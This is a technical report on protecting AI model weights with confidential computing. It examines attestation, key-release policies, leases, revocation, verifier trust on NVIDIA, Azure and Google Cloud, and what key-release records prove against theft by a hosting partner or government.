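The key-release policy appears in two rows. In NVIDIA's text, the model provider defines the policy and the authority enforces it. But whoever can edit the copy that the broker reads decides who receives *K*. A developer should therefore ask for both the contractual right to write the policy and technical control over that copy, such as a signature that the broker checks.

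In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer first builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights and defines the policy, then places the keys and the policy in a key management system on the customer's premises. Next, the partner sets up the firmware and the GPU mode and launches the image. The VM then goes through an exchange like the one above, in which the broker confirms both the requester's identity and the verifier's result. The inference service accepts requests only after it has read the weights.

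The verifier refuses evidence that is stale or that shows unexpected firmware, unexpected VM measurements, disabled security features or an unapproved GPU state. It also refuses evidence if the certificates and related data behind it have been revoked. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must fail closed, meaning that it refuses if an item is missing or mismatched.

NVIDIA's list of threats that the design does not cover includes side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar traces), physical attacks, vulnerable inference code inside the VM and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. The customer also has to accept the risk that the developer supplies a malicious image. The partner can still turn off the servers or block the network, since confidential computing does not protect availability.

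Excluding a compromised key-release administrator is a serious limitation when the key store is on the customer's premises. If the partner's staff run that store, a rogue administrator or anyone acting on a government's orders would be inside the partner. NVIDIA separates key-release authority from host administration by default, which helps against a single rogue employee but much less against an employer who directs both teams. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* leaves ownership of each service to be decided for each deployment. When the goal is to protect the model, it gives the developer control of the model-key policy and the customer control of infrastructure and availability.

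NVIDIA built and validated the design with two products from Fortanix, a security company. One product checks the attestation and issues certificates to VMs that pass. The other stores or wraps the model keys and releases them under the policy. Each test server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The architecture could use other key managers that support attestation in place of Fortanix's.

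A parallel design for Kubernetes, software that schedules programs across many servers, uses mostly open-source parts. Its attestation system, Trustee, consists of a key broker, a verifier and a service that supplies reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for Kubernetes, the open-source stack does not include the key vault, which needs a hardware-backed product. A developer using the stack must still decide whose HSM will hold the wrapping key.

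### A release policy for the 200 VMs

By default, Trustee refuses any client that has not presented valid evidence from a TEE, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. The partner, or anyone else, can meet this requirement by running software of its own choice in a genuine TEE. The example GPU policy in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* is deliberately simple. It requires each device to be a GPU whose measurements match the expected values, so a GPU anywhere could pass. The developer has to add conditions specific to its deployment.

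Suppose that each of the 200 VMs runs on an Intel server with eight Blackwell GPUs and uses the whole server. The policy then covers 200 servers and 1,600 GPUs. It might look like this, with field names from the draft by Kostal and colleagues for the VM and from Intel's sample token for the GPUs:

| Condition | Field | Accepted value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved image | tdx_mrtd, tdx_rtmr0 to tdx_rtmr3 | The reference values for image 14 |
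| Minimum Intel firmware | tdx_seamsvn, attester_tcb_status, attester_tcb_date | TDX module at or above the set version; platform up to date; security level no older than the set date |
| VM debugging off | tdx_td_attributes_debug | False |
| GPU state | measres, secboot, dbgstat | Measurements match, secure boot on and debugging disabled, for all eight GPUs |
| GPU software | x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version, x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | A version on the developer's list |
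| Approved server | platform_instance_id | One of 200 listed identifiers |
| Approved GPUs | ueid | The eight identifiers listed for that server |
| Linked and fresh evidence | ear_all_submods_bound, eat_nonce | "True", with the nonce issued for this request |
| Key | Key ID in the request | The data key for this model and this partner |

A request must meet every condition. A real policy would use one verifier's field names, and the developer would have to confirm that the verifier supplies every field. Intel's sample token, for instance, has no separate field for confidential mode, so the approved image should also check the mode before it requests the key.

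The last two hardware conditions are important because they tie key release to specific machines. The list of identifiers prevents a genuine server elsewhere from receiving *K*, even if it runs the approved image. Pairing each server with its eight GPUs also exposes a substituted GPU report, although the list needs an update whenever the partner replaces a GPU. The AMD version of this policy would list chip identifiers and accept only reports that contain a listed identifier. These conditions work only if the signing keys inside the listed chips remain secret.

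Updating the approved image creates a weak point. Suppose the developer fixes a flaw in its inference server and releases image 15. It adds the new reference values to the policy, and the partner restarts the VMs in batches. Until the developer removes image 14 from the policy, the partner can still boot the flawed version and receive *K*. The developer should therefore set an end date for the old image when it approves the new one.

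Under NVIDIA's procedure, whenever the image's measurements change, the broker releases no production keys until somebody has approved the new values. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* applies the same rule in an emergency. The partner may relaunch or replace a VM to restore service, but if that changes a measured component, the VM gets no key until a reviewer has registered the new measurement.

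The developer can test the policy before using it to protect real weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* starts with a harmless sample key, which an approved VM should receive. The testers then present an unapproved image, altered launch settings, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired certificates, and the broker should refuse to release the key each time. These tests are useful for finding missing or misconfigured conditions, but they don't protect against an administrator who changes the policy afterwards.

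### One data key or several

The 200 VMs share one data key. A developer with several partners could use that key for all partners or encrypt the weights separately for each one. Fortanix advertises packaging the encrypted model once and deploying it to any number of customers, which is simpler and suggests a single data key.

Even with a separate key for each partner, a thief who gets one partner's key and ciphertext has the whole model, because every ciphertext contains the same weights. Separate keys do let the developer retire one partner's key without affecting the others. If a stolen key turns up, the developer can also tell which deployment leaked it. Stolen decrypted weights can't be traced this way, because all copies are identical.

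As an intermediate option, the developer can encrypt the weights only once, with a single data key, and wrap that key under a different wrapping key for each partner. It can then cut off one partner by disabling that partner's wrapping key, but a leaked data key would still decrypt every partner's copy.

Encrypting the model under a separate key for each VM would mean 200 ciphertexts, or 200 terabytes for a one-terabyte model, with little gain in secrecy. Using a new data key for each model version is much more worthwhile. It is the only kind of separation that clearly limits the damage from a stolen key, because a key stolen this year will not decrypt next year's model.

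### Release at boot or a sealed key

In NVIDIA's design, the VM requests *K* each time it starts. The broker checks new evidence against the current policy and adds an entry to the release record. If the developer has disabled the key, decryption fails at startup and the service does not run.

The alternative is to seal the key after the first release. The VM encrypts *K* with another key that only the same chip can derive, ideally only while it runs the same software, and stores the result on its disk. After a restart it can recover *K* without contacting the broker. CENSUS describes the basis for this on Intel processors, a secret unique to each chip from which the processor derives sealing keys. In that account the sealing keys serve the small enclaves of Intel's SGX, so a developer can't assume that a whole confidential VM has the same facility. (Trustee's "sealed secrets" are something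 else. They are protected secrets that the VM receives through the broker.)

Sealing helps a site with poor connections, but it leaves the developer with less control and less evidence. A VM could restart 50 times after a single entry in the release record, and the developer could not refuse any of those restarts, even after learning of a flaw in the image or the firmware. For valuable weights, releasing the key at every boot is the better default, and a developer that allows sealing should make the sealed copy expire.

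### Leases and repeated attestation

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. A developer can require later checks by using a lease. The broker then gives permission for a limited period, and the VM must pass a new check before the period ends. If the VM doesn't, its software stops the service and erases the weights.

Let *L* be the length of the lease and *r* the time between renewals. If the developer withdraws permission just after a renewal, the VM can continue for a time *L*. If the broker fails just before a renewal is due, the VM has *L* − *r* left. For the 200 VMs, three possible settings work out as follows:

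| Lease (*L*) | Renewal (*r*) | Checks per hour | Shortest outage that could stop a VM | Longest run after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 400 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | About 17 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | About 8 | 6 days | 7 days |

The number of checks is manageable in all three cases, but it is harder to choose between quick withdrawal and tolerance of outages. A lease of about a day seems a sensible starting point for a large deployment, because it gives engineers half a day to repair the broker.

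The broker cannot erase a VM's memory, so the lease works only if the software in the VM enforces it. The developer can check in advance that it does, because the release policy admits only approved images. But an intruder who has taken over the running VM can ignore the deadline. The VM also needs a clock that the host cannot turn back.

Kostal and colleagues assume that the VM's processor and GPUs stay the same after setup, and require a full new attestation if anything changes. They also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. Developers commonly split a large model across several GPUs that exchange data over such links, so they would need to establish separately that the links are protected.

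### Revocation after release

The developer can revoke access by disabling the data key, removing a server from the policy or destroying the wrapping key. From then on, the broker will refuse the affected requests, but a VM that already has the weights in memory keeps running until it restarts or its lease ends. The developer can ask the partner to turn the server off but cannot force the partner to do so.

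Fortanix says that its system revokes the key and terminates the workload on any deviation from the verified attestation. This is plausible for a VM whose software follows the broker's instructions, but the broker cannot erase a copy of *K* that somebody made before the revocation.

Changing the data key has a similar limit. The developer can encrypt the weights under a new key and tell the partner to delete the old ciphertext, but the old key still decrypts any copy that the partner or an intruder has kept. Changing the key therefore protects weights the developer has not yet delivered. It helps with delivered weights only if the old key never leaked or every copy of the old ciphertext is gone.

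### When the broker is unreachable

If the system fails closed, an outage of the key service can also make the model unavailable. VMs that are already running can continue unless a lease runs out, but a VM that restarts cannot load the weights. After a power cut at the partner's site, all 200 VMs would be waiting for the broker at once.

Restarts also occur for routine reasons. In its release notes for confidential computing on Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA listed missing key rotation as a known issue and told users to terminate and relaunch their VMs to obtain new encryption keys. If each of the 200 VMs restarted once a month, the broker would handle six or seven releases a day. At that rate, it would be hard to keep the key service offline between releases, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest doing for the riskiest models.

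Key release depends on several services besides the broker. When Intel's service checks a VM with NVIDIA GPUs, it normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and during a long delay the nonce may expire. Intel recommends that clients retry. It also offers a local verifier for the GPU evidence, but the verifier still gets its reference manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

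If a key release depends on four services that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four are available 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time. No VM can restart during the remaining 35 hours or so each year. Redundant copies of the broker reduce this downtime, but NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves redundancy for Trustee to the operator and does not cover it in the release.

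For sites without an outside connection, NVIDIA recommends storing the GPU reference values locally in advance. The site also needs a local verifier, broker and key store. Somebody has to bring in new revocation data, or the verifier will keep accepting hardware that the manufacturer has revoked. An on-site broker removes the partner's need for an outside connection, but it puts the machine that handles *K* in the partner's building. If the partner also administers the broker, the partner's staff can change the policy that is supposed to restrict them.

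## Azure and Google Cloud: who checks the evidence and who holds the key

On Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, a developer can buy the whole release procedure as a service. The cloud partner then runs the verifier, the key store and the logging system as well as the servers. This saves the developer a lot of engineering, but it means the partner checks the evidence from its own machines.

### Azure's firmware layer and virtual TPM

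Microsoft offers one machine size in its confidential H100 series. Each machine has an AMD processor and one H100 with 94 GB of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least eleven machines.

Azure runs a layer of Microsoft firmware, called a paravisor, inside each confidential VM, beneath the customer's operating system. According to *OpenHCL*, a Microsoft presentation by Oo, the paravisor has a higher privilege level than the operating system and emulates devices that ordinary systems expect to find. Microsoft built it so that customers could move mostly unmodified operating systems into confidential VMs.

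The paravisor also provides a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is normally a separate chip that records hashes of the boot software in registers, called PCRs, and signs their values. Azure does the same in software. PCRs work like Intel's RTMRs.

Azure's evidence therefore has two layers, according to Microsoft's design documentation. The AMD report covers the paravisor, the virtual TPM and the VM's boot firmware, while a statement signed by the virtual TPM covers the operating system. The AMD report links the two by including a hash of a block of data that contains the TPM's public signing key. A verifier can follow the chain from AMD to the processor, then to the virtual TPM, and then to the operating system.

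This arrangement means the developer has to trust the paravisor. Red Hat points out that the operating system can use the virtual TPM only through its public interface and cannot inspect its internals. A malicious paravisor could sign false boot measurements, and it would have enough privilege to read the weights in the VM's memory. To guard against this, the developer can check the paravisor's own measurement in the AMD report, but only if they know what value to expect.

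### Azure Attestation and Secure Key Release

Azure's verifier is called Microsoft Azure Attestation. Secure Key Release is a function of two Microsoft key stores, Key Vault Premium and Managed HSM, which release a key to a VM that presents a suitable attestation token. Microsoft describes the procedure for an AMD confidential VM:

1. A client program in the VM collects the evidence and sends it to Azure Attestation.
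2. Azure Attestation checks the evidence and returns a signed token, valid for eight hours. The token contains a public encryption key that belongs to the virtual TPM.
3. The VM sends the token to the key store, with an access credential for an identity that may request this key.
4. The key store compares the token's issuer and contents with the release policy attached to the key.
5. If they match, it encrypts the key to the TPM's public key and returns the result.

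In Microsoft's example, the key that leaves the HSM is the private half of a key pair. Such keys are unsuitable for encrypting a terabyte directly, so the VM would use the private key to decrypt the data key. Anyone who copies the private key can decrypt every data key that the developer has wrapped with that key pair, so a developer using this procedure should create a new pair for each model version.

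The sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* is far too loose for valuable weights. It requires only that the VM runs on SEV-SNP and that Azure rates it as compliant. Any such VM on Azure with the access credential would pass.

Developers can add conditions, but under Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, each condition can test only whether a field equals a fixed value. A policy can therefore list acceptable firmware versions but cannot set a minimum. It also cannot check a nonce that changes with every request, so how fresh the evidence is depends on the token's eight-hour lifetime.

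The contents of the token are a more serious limitation. Microsoft's sample token has no GPU fields. It lists which PCRs Azure Attestation checked (0 to 7) but not their values. The key store cannot use such a token to determine which operating system image started, whether the NVIDIA driver is approved, or whether the GPU is in confidential mode.

On this path, the developer has to check the GPU separately. Software in the VM could do this before it requests the key, but the partner might start an image that omits the check, and a policy based on the sample token's fields would still release the key. Azure Attestation also accepts customer-written policies. Before relying on Secure Key Release, a developer should find out whether such a policy can test the PCR values.

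Kostal and colleagues propose a common token format that would bring GPU evidence into the decision. However, the format covers Intel VMs on Azure, and the H100 machines have AMD processors. They published a new version of the draft in July 2026.

### Google's Confidential Space

Google Cloud's confidential H100 machines use Intel TDX. A developer can run either an ordinary confidential VM with its own operating system or Confidential Space, a locked-down system image from Google that starts a container (a packaged program) supplied by the developer. Google's own key release procedure uses GPU evidence only in Confidential Space.

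On Google Cloud, the verifier is Google Cloud Attestation. Google Cloud says the service collects endorsements from the hardware makers and keeps its own reference values and policies. It returns a signed token, which the VM presents to other services. To use a key in Cloud KMS, Google's key store, the VM first presents the token to Google's identity system. If the VM meets the conditions the developer has set there, in what Google calls a workload identity pool, it receives a short-lived credential. The VM uses this credential to ask Cloud KMS to decrypt the data key with the wrapping key, which stays in the key store.

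Using the fields in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, a developer can make key release conditional on a particular container, a production version of the system image, a GPU in confidential mode, and particular driver and VBIOS versions. Confidential Space supports one H100 per VM. Requiring confidential mode alone would be too weak because, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, that field attests only to the GPU driver, not the whole device. The policy should also require an attested GPU whose identifier is on the developer's list.

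The token contains much less about the processor. Its two TDX fields give a firmware status and a date. An up-to-date status means that the firmware was current when Google began installing it, and Google does not guarantee that its servers have kept up with Intel's updates since then. The documented fields include neither the TDX measurements nor an identifier for the processor. The developer has to take Google's word that the approved system image started on a properly patched server.

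Google also maintains the system image, so the developer's policy has to follow Google's release schedule. An image counts as "latest" for about a month and as "stable" for about six. Google advises against requiring the latest image for long-running programs. The VM fetches a new default token every hour, and once Google publishes a newer image, a running VM would fail that requirement even though nothing in it had changed.

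The following table compares both tokens with the release policy suggested earlier for the 200 VMs.

| Condition | Azure's sample token for an AMD VM | Google's Confidential Space token |
|---|---|---|
| Approved image | Firmware measurement; PCR numbers without values | Container digest; Google's status for the system image |
| Processor firmware | Version numbers | Status and date, as of Google's rollout |
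| Approved server | VM identifier, no chip identifier | VM identifier, project and zone, no chip identifier |
| GPU state and software | None | Confidential mode, driver and VBIOS versions |
| Approved GPU | None | GPU identifier |
| Nonce | One, empty in the sample | Up to six in a custom token |
| VM's public key | Yes, from the virtual TPM | No separate field |

The last row matters if someone steals a token. On Azure, the thief would receive only a key encrypted to the original VM's TPM. Google's default procedure has no equivalent step, so a developer that wants this protection would need its own broker, which could require a hash of the VM's public key in one of the nonce fields.

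### Ordinary confidential VMs on Google Cloud

A developer that uses an ordinary confidential VM can collect the raw TDX quote and check it with its own software, and it may have to. Google's overview lists TDX among the technologies its attestation service supports, but Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* restricts the service to VMs with AMD SEV, an older AMD technology. The second page gives instructions for this specific use, so a developer with H100 machines should plan to run its own verifier.

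The GPU needs a separate check. Google recommends Secure Boot, which lets the VM load only GPU drivers signed by the publisher of its operating system. Google also supplies an open-source tool to check the GPU itself. Secure Boot confirms that a driver is signed but doesn't identify its version, so the developer should still measure the driver as part of its image.

Google also reports that GPU attestation sometimes fails with a mismatch in one measurement. Until Google and NVIDIA fix the problem, the remedy is to stop the VM completely and start it again. A policy that fails closed would refuse the key to a healthy machine when this happens. If it happens often, staff may start to dismiss mismatches as a known bug and could then miss a real attack.

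### Which parts the developer can replace

| Function | Azure | Google Cloud | Can the developer replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the verifier | Microsoft | Google | Yes for its own checks; for release from Key Vault, Microsoft's documentation is contradictory |
| Sign the token | Microsoft | Google | Only by replacing the verifier |
| Store the key | Microsoft | Google | Yes, with an outside key manager or its own broker |
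| Log key requests | Microsoft | Google | Yes, if it also moves the key |
| Supply the VM's firmware layer | Microsoft | Google | No |

Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on whether Key Vault accepts tokens from other verifiers. In its FAQ on Secure Key Release, Microsoft states that Key Vault accepts only tokens from Azure Attestation. In its description of the policy language, it says that another service may work if its signing certificate chains to the certificate authority DigiCert and its tokens contain the expected fields. These requirements are detailed enough to suggest that a substitute is technically possible, but a developer would have to test it and probably could not expect Microsoft's support if it later stopped working.

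Google makes it easier to keep the key outside its own cloud. Google Cloud lists an external key manager from Thales, a security company, among the services that rely on its tokens. It also issues tokens that anyone can check offline against a root certificate, which would suit a broker on the developer's premises. The tokens have fields for Amazon's access-control system, so the key could stay with a competing cloud provider. Those fields cover the container, project, zone and status of the system image, but not the GPU.

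### The partner as its own examiner

*The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* (2026), a page of essays on security, states the main objection to these arrangements. If a cloud provider both runs the TEE and verifies its attestation, the customer still has to trust the provider, even though confidential computing was supposed to remove that need.

An attacker who wants the weights might control the partner's verifier. The attacker could be the partner itself, a government that can give it orders, or an intruder who has stolen the verifier's signing key. The verifier issues a token for an approved VM that does not exist, and the token contains a public key that the attacker created. The attacker also needs an access credential, which on both clouds comes from the partner's identity system. The token's signature is genuine and every condition is met, so the key store releases the decryption key.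 The partner already stores the encrypted weights, so the attacker now has the model.

The developer's record would show an ordinary key release to an approved machine. If the attacker also controls the key store or its log, there may be no entry. The hardware can work correctly throughout, because the attack doesn't involve the confidential VMs.

Even if the partner issues no false tokens, it decides how strict the check is. According to Microsoft, Azure Attestation uses Intel security data from a Microsoft cache that also defines the baseline for Azure's machines. Microsoft says this reduces failures caused by revoked or invalid Intel certificates. The cache does make the service more reliable, but it also gives Microsoft a say in how soon a revocation by Intel takes effect.

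Dividing these systems among teams, like NVIDIA's separation of roles, hinders a rogue administrator but does little against an order that binds the whole company.

### The providers' answer

Microsoft has moved its verifier into a TEE of its own, an Intel SGX enclave that checks evidence, evaluates policies and signs tokens. In the documentation for its programming library, Microsoft even claims that no Microsoft operator could tamper with the service.

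Customers can test part of this claim. The certificate for the token-signing key includes an SGX quote containing a hash of that key, which shows that the key belongs to an enclave. To check whose enclave it is, the customer compares the quote's MRSIGNER field with a value that Microsoft provides on request. MRSIGNER identifies the key that signed the enclave's program, not the program itself, so the comparison would still succeed if Microsoft signed an altered verifier with the same key. The enclave therefore protects well against an individual operator but only weakly against Microsoft as a company.

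The timing of this test also limits its value. Key Vault decides whether to accept a token, so a developer that examines the verifier's enclave separately may find a problem only after Key Vault has released the key.

The HSMs are the second safeguard. Microsoft's *Azure offerings* describes Managed HSM as single-tenant, meaning that customers do not share an HSM. Each customer also appoints the administrators who control its keys. Customers can now verify that a particular key was generated and is stored in a certified HSM, according to *General Availability*, Microsoft's announcement of key attestation (chenkaren, 2025). The HSM supplies a signed statement about the key, which the customer checks with an open-source script. According to Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation*, the script traces the signatures both to Marvell, the HSM manufacturer, and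 to a certificate signed by Microsoft.

Key attestation would expose a provider that kept the key in ordinary software while claiming to use an HSM, but it would not detect a false token. Secure Key Release works only with exportable keys, so a working HSM will release the key to anyone who appears to meet the policy. The policy may also change. In Microsoft's example, it is marked as mutable, so an administrator with the right permission could loosen it.

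Microsoft has also published the firmware of a new HSM that it is building into every new Azure server, along with an outside audit report. A presentation at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, describes OpenHCL as Azure's new open-source paravisor. Unless the developer can build the published source code and get the same measurement that appears in the AMD report, they can study the code but can't tell whether Azure is running it.

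Google Cloud says it applies its own security standards rather than relying only on the hardware makers' claims. This helps a customer that worries about faulty hardware or careless patching, but a developer that worries about Google itself gains more from the option to keep its keys elsewhere.

### Checking the chip's evidence independently

A developer can avoid relying on the partner's verdict by checking the signed evidence itself. On Azure, Microsoft's *Leverage virtual TPMs in Azure confidential VMs* explains how to read the AMD report from inside the VM and confirms that customers may verify it themselves. *Crate az_snp_vtpm*, the documentation of an open-source library, shows how to check the report against AMD's certificates without using Microsoft's verifier. For a confidential GPU machine, the developer's verifier would need to do the following:

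1. Check AMD's signature on the report, the chip identifier, the firmware version and the measurement of the paravisor.
2. Hash the data attached to the report, compare the result with the report's free field and read the TPM's public key from the data.
3. Use that key to check the TPM's signature on the PCR values and on the verifier's nonce.
4. Recalculate the PCR values from the boot log and compare the logged components, including the NVIDIA driver, with the approved image.
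5. Check the GPU's report and its link to this VM. The attached data has room for 64 bytes from the VM, enough for the hash that joins the nonce, the public key and the GPU report.

Azure also certifies the TPM's key with a Microsoft certificate, but the developer's verifier doesn't need that certificate because the AMD report already covers the key. The check also provides the chip identifier that Microsoft's sample token omits, so a developer can enforce its list of approved servers on Azure.

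The procedure is shorter on Google Cloud because the TDX quote covers the boot measurements directly. In CENSUS's view, its manual check takes more work than using Intel's verifier but does not require the customer to trust another service.

If the key remains in Key Vault, Microsoft's token is enough to release it, even if the developer's own verifier rejects the evidence. The developer might detect a bad machine but could not stop the release unless its verifier controlled at least part of the key.

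### Moving or splitting the key

The most direct solution is for the developer to run the key broker on its own premises and keep the wrapping key in its own HSM. The partner then has no key store to bypass or log to edit, and the developer can refuse any machine that fails its check. CENSUS recommends an external broker when revocation, auditing and oversight take priority, but warns that a broker reachable from the public internet gives attackers another target.

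The developer gets the full benefit only if it also moves the verifier. If a broker in the developer's office accepts Google's tokens, a false token would cause it to release the key, even though Google cannot take the key from the HSM. The developer's log would then be complete and unaltered, but its entry for that release would be wrong. The same applies to any key manager, from Thales or another company, that relies on the cloud provider's verdict.

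A developer that wants to keep the cloud's key service can split the data key. It creates a random string *K*₁ of the same length as *K* and calculates

*K*₂ = *K* ⊕ *K*₁,

where ⊕ compares the two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The VM recovers *K* as *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂, but either part alone reveals nothing about *K*. The developer stores *K*₁ with the partner under the partner's release procedure. It keeps *K*₂ in its own broker, which checks the chip's evidence directly.

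To decrypt the weights outside an approved VM, an attacker now has to defeat both procedures or break into a VM that has received both parts. A false token from the partner yields only *K*₁, and a break-in at the developer's broker yields only *K*₂. The drawback is that no VM can restart when either service is down. This seems reasonable for valuable weights, and the arrangement needs no cooperation from the partner beyond its normal service.

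### Verifiers from Intel and NVIDIA

Developers that do not want to build a verifier can use one from a chip maker. NVIDIA runs its Remote Attestation Service for GPUs, and Intel Trust Authority can combine its own check of a TDX quote with NVIDIA's result. Neither company runs the partner's servers, and the partner cannot sign tokens as either company.

A broker could require tokens from both the partner and Intel, each for the same quote and nonce. An attacker who controlled only one verifier would then fail. Intel documents its combined check for TDX VMs, so it suits Google's H100 machines better than Azure's AMD-based ones. Key Vault might not accept Intel's token anyway, so on Azure the developer's own broker would have to do the second check.

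Two verifiers can still depend on the same source. Intel normally passes GPU evidence on to NVIDIA, so a developer that asks both companies to verify a GPU gets NVIDIA's assessment twice. Similarly, any verifier that accepts a TDX quote relies on Intel's certificates, no matter who runs the verifier.

NVIDIA recommends its hosted service, which it labels the most secure option in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. NVIDIA also lets customers verify GPUs themselves. *GPU Evidence Verification* describes a local verifier that runs inside the customer's program. *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that stores manifests and revocation data for sites without an outside connection. Access to Trust Outpost requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

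Like Intel's local verifier, these versions help during an outage but still depend on measurements that NVIDIA signed. If the partner runs Trust Outpost at its own site, the developer must again rely on the partner's verdict, which may be based on old revocation data.

### Public append-only logs

A different remedy is to use an append-only log to make changes hard to hide. Each new entry changes a hash that depends on all earlier entries. Anyone who kept an old copy of this hash can detect if the operator later alters or removes an entry.

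Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from customers' devices. *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* describes how Apple publishes every production build in a transparency log, and how the devices communicate only with servers whose measurements appear in it. Apple also provides a test environment where outsiders can examine the software. If Apple ran a special build to spy on one customer, it would have to publish the build, or the customer's device would refuse to connect.

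For model weights, the key broker would take the place of the device. It would release the data key only if the measurements of the paravisor, the boot firmware and the developer's image all appeared in a public log. A partner under secret orders to install altered firmware would then have to publish the firmware's measurement in the log, and researchers and other customers could ask what had changed. The log would be most valuable for the firmware the partner supplies, since the developer already knows what is in its own image. This approach would depend on Microsoft and Google publishing every firmware release, with source code or at least a file that outsiders can analyse.

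The log would not help against a false token that lists approved measurements, because those measurements would all be in the log even though no such machine existed. To counter that attack, the developer needs the chip's signed evidence. Logging every token would still be worthwhile, but only if the broker refused tokens absent from the log. The developer could then look for tokens that match none of its VMs.

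Azure offers a confidential ledger whose entries nobody can erase or modify, and a developer could use it to preserve records of key releases. But Microsoft operates both the ledger and the key store, so a release that the key store never reported would not appear in the ledger. The developer should also regularly save the ledger's latest hash outside Azure, so that it can detect later changes without relying on Microsoft.

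### Trust in chip makers and closed firmware

A developer that uses its own verifier and broker no longer relies on the partner's tokens, but it still relies on the companies that certify the chips. Intel, for example, can alter a quote and sign it again. CENSUS traced this ability to how Intel issues certificates. Normally, a device creates its own key pair and sends only the public half to be certified. For TDX servers, Intel keeps a root key for each processor in an HSM and can derive the platform's private key from it.

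Comparing each token with the quote, as CENSUS advises, would not catch a careful forgery by Intel, because the false quote could contain exactly the values the developer expects. A second verifier would not help either, because both verifiers would accept Intel's signature.

To steal the weights, someone with a forged quote must also reach the developer's broker, present the right credentials and obtain the ciphertext, which is in the partner's storage. Intel would thus need the partner's help, or somebody would need power over both. Microsoft, Google, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in the United States. Adding Intel's or NVIDIA's verifier gives real protection against a foreign government that can pressure a local data centre, but much less against the US government, which could in principle give orders to all five companies.

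NVIDIA is in a similar position for the GPU, and outsiders have few ways to check its work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies the driver's kernel module as the system's only open-source component and relies on reasoned speculation for parts that its experiments could not reach.

The last dependency is the partner's firmware, which runs inside the VM or starts it. CENSUS concluded that without the source code of Google's virtual firmware, a customer could only accept it blindly or reverse-engineer it. A developer can at least record the firmware's measurement and refuse any new value until Google explains the change. That would reveal a later substitution, but not a weakness present from the start.

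## What a record of key releases proves

A release record is most useful when the developer runs its own verifier and key broker, checks the chip makers' signatures itself and keeps the log on its own premises. Even if all of this is true for the 200 VMs, and the processors, GPUs and verifier work as designed, the record doesn't cover everything the developer wants to know.

### One entry in the record

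When the VM on server 117 restarts, the broker might write the following entry (with invented values):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,817 |
| Nonce issued | 14 October 2026, 03:12:07 |
| Evidence received | 03:12:09 |
| Server | Platform identifier 117 on the developer's list |
| GPUs | Eight identifiers, all listed for server 117 |
| Measurements | TDX module, firmware and boot registers; all match image 14 |
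| VM's public key | *pk*, as committed to in the quote |
| Policy version | 31 |
| Key requested | Data key for this model and this partner |
| Decision | Released at 03:12:10, encrypted to *pk* |

On these assumptions, the entry proves that between 03:12:07 and 03:12:09 the processor in server 117 signed a quote for a VM that had started image 14. It also proves that the broker then sent the data key in a form that only the holder of the VM's private key could decrypt.

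Intel's certificate chain establishes the server's identity, and the quote establishes the measurements and the public key. Anyone with the raw files can recheck these facts. The hardware doesn't sign the times, the policy version or the decision, so for those a reader has to trust the broker's software and the people who run it. A TDX quote doesn't contain a clock reading, so the nonce is the only way to date it, and only the broker knows when it issued the nonce.

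The entry does not prove that anybody decrypted the weights. The connection might have failed at 03:12:11, or the VM might have crashed while loading the model. The developer can get evidence of decryption by having the approved image send a message, signed with the VM's private key, once the weights are in GPU memory. Lease renewals give similar evidence, since a renewal at noon shows that the VM was still running then.

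The entry also doesn't prove that the key or the weights stayed on server 117. *RATS and Behavioral Evidence* (2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, distinguishes whether a system is in a trustworthy state, which attestation addresses, from what the system actually did.

### What existing logs contain

Commercial key services already log requests, though usually with less detail than the entry above. Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can request keys from AWS's key store. The sample entries in AWS's *Logging API calls for the Nitro Enclaves with Amazon CloudTrail* include the time, the caller, the key, the enclave's identifier and a hash of its software image. They do not include the signed attestation document, so an auditor who has only the log cannot repeat the signature check. The log files are also in no particular order, so a developer has good reason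 to number its own entries.

According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, the attestation fields appear only if the request contained a signed attestation document. So if the developer allows only attested machines to decrypt, any successful decryption without those fields needs an explanation.

Microsoft lists key releases and failed requests among the operations that Azure's Managed HSM logs. Its published sample entry, which is for a backup, contains the time, the caller's identity and network address, and the result, but no attestation evidence. An entry for a key release may contain more, so a developer should generate one and inspect it before relying on it. Customers must turn this logging on and can delete logs they no longer want.

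Anjuna, a confidential computing company, offers a key broker that works with Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys. Vault replaces response data in its log with hashes by default. Anjuna's *Audit logging* explains how to exempt the attestation evidence so that it stays readable in the log. A developer that keeps the default needs to store the evidence separately, because a hash can confirm that a copy is the right one but can't be used to reconstruct the evidence.

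### Which thefts leave a trace

The main ways to steal the weights differ in what they would add to the developer's records:

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the developer's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or stolen machine identity | A signing key that the verifier accepts for a listed server | A release to that server, perhaps when it did not boot |
| Unapproved image | Permission to change the release policy | A release with an unfamiliar measurement or policy version |
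| Direct use of the wrapping key | Access to the HSM | Nothing in the release record; a decryption in the HSM's log |
| Reading memory after a lawful release | A weakness in the hardware or firmware | Only the lawful release |
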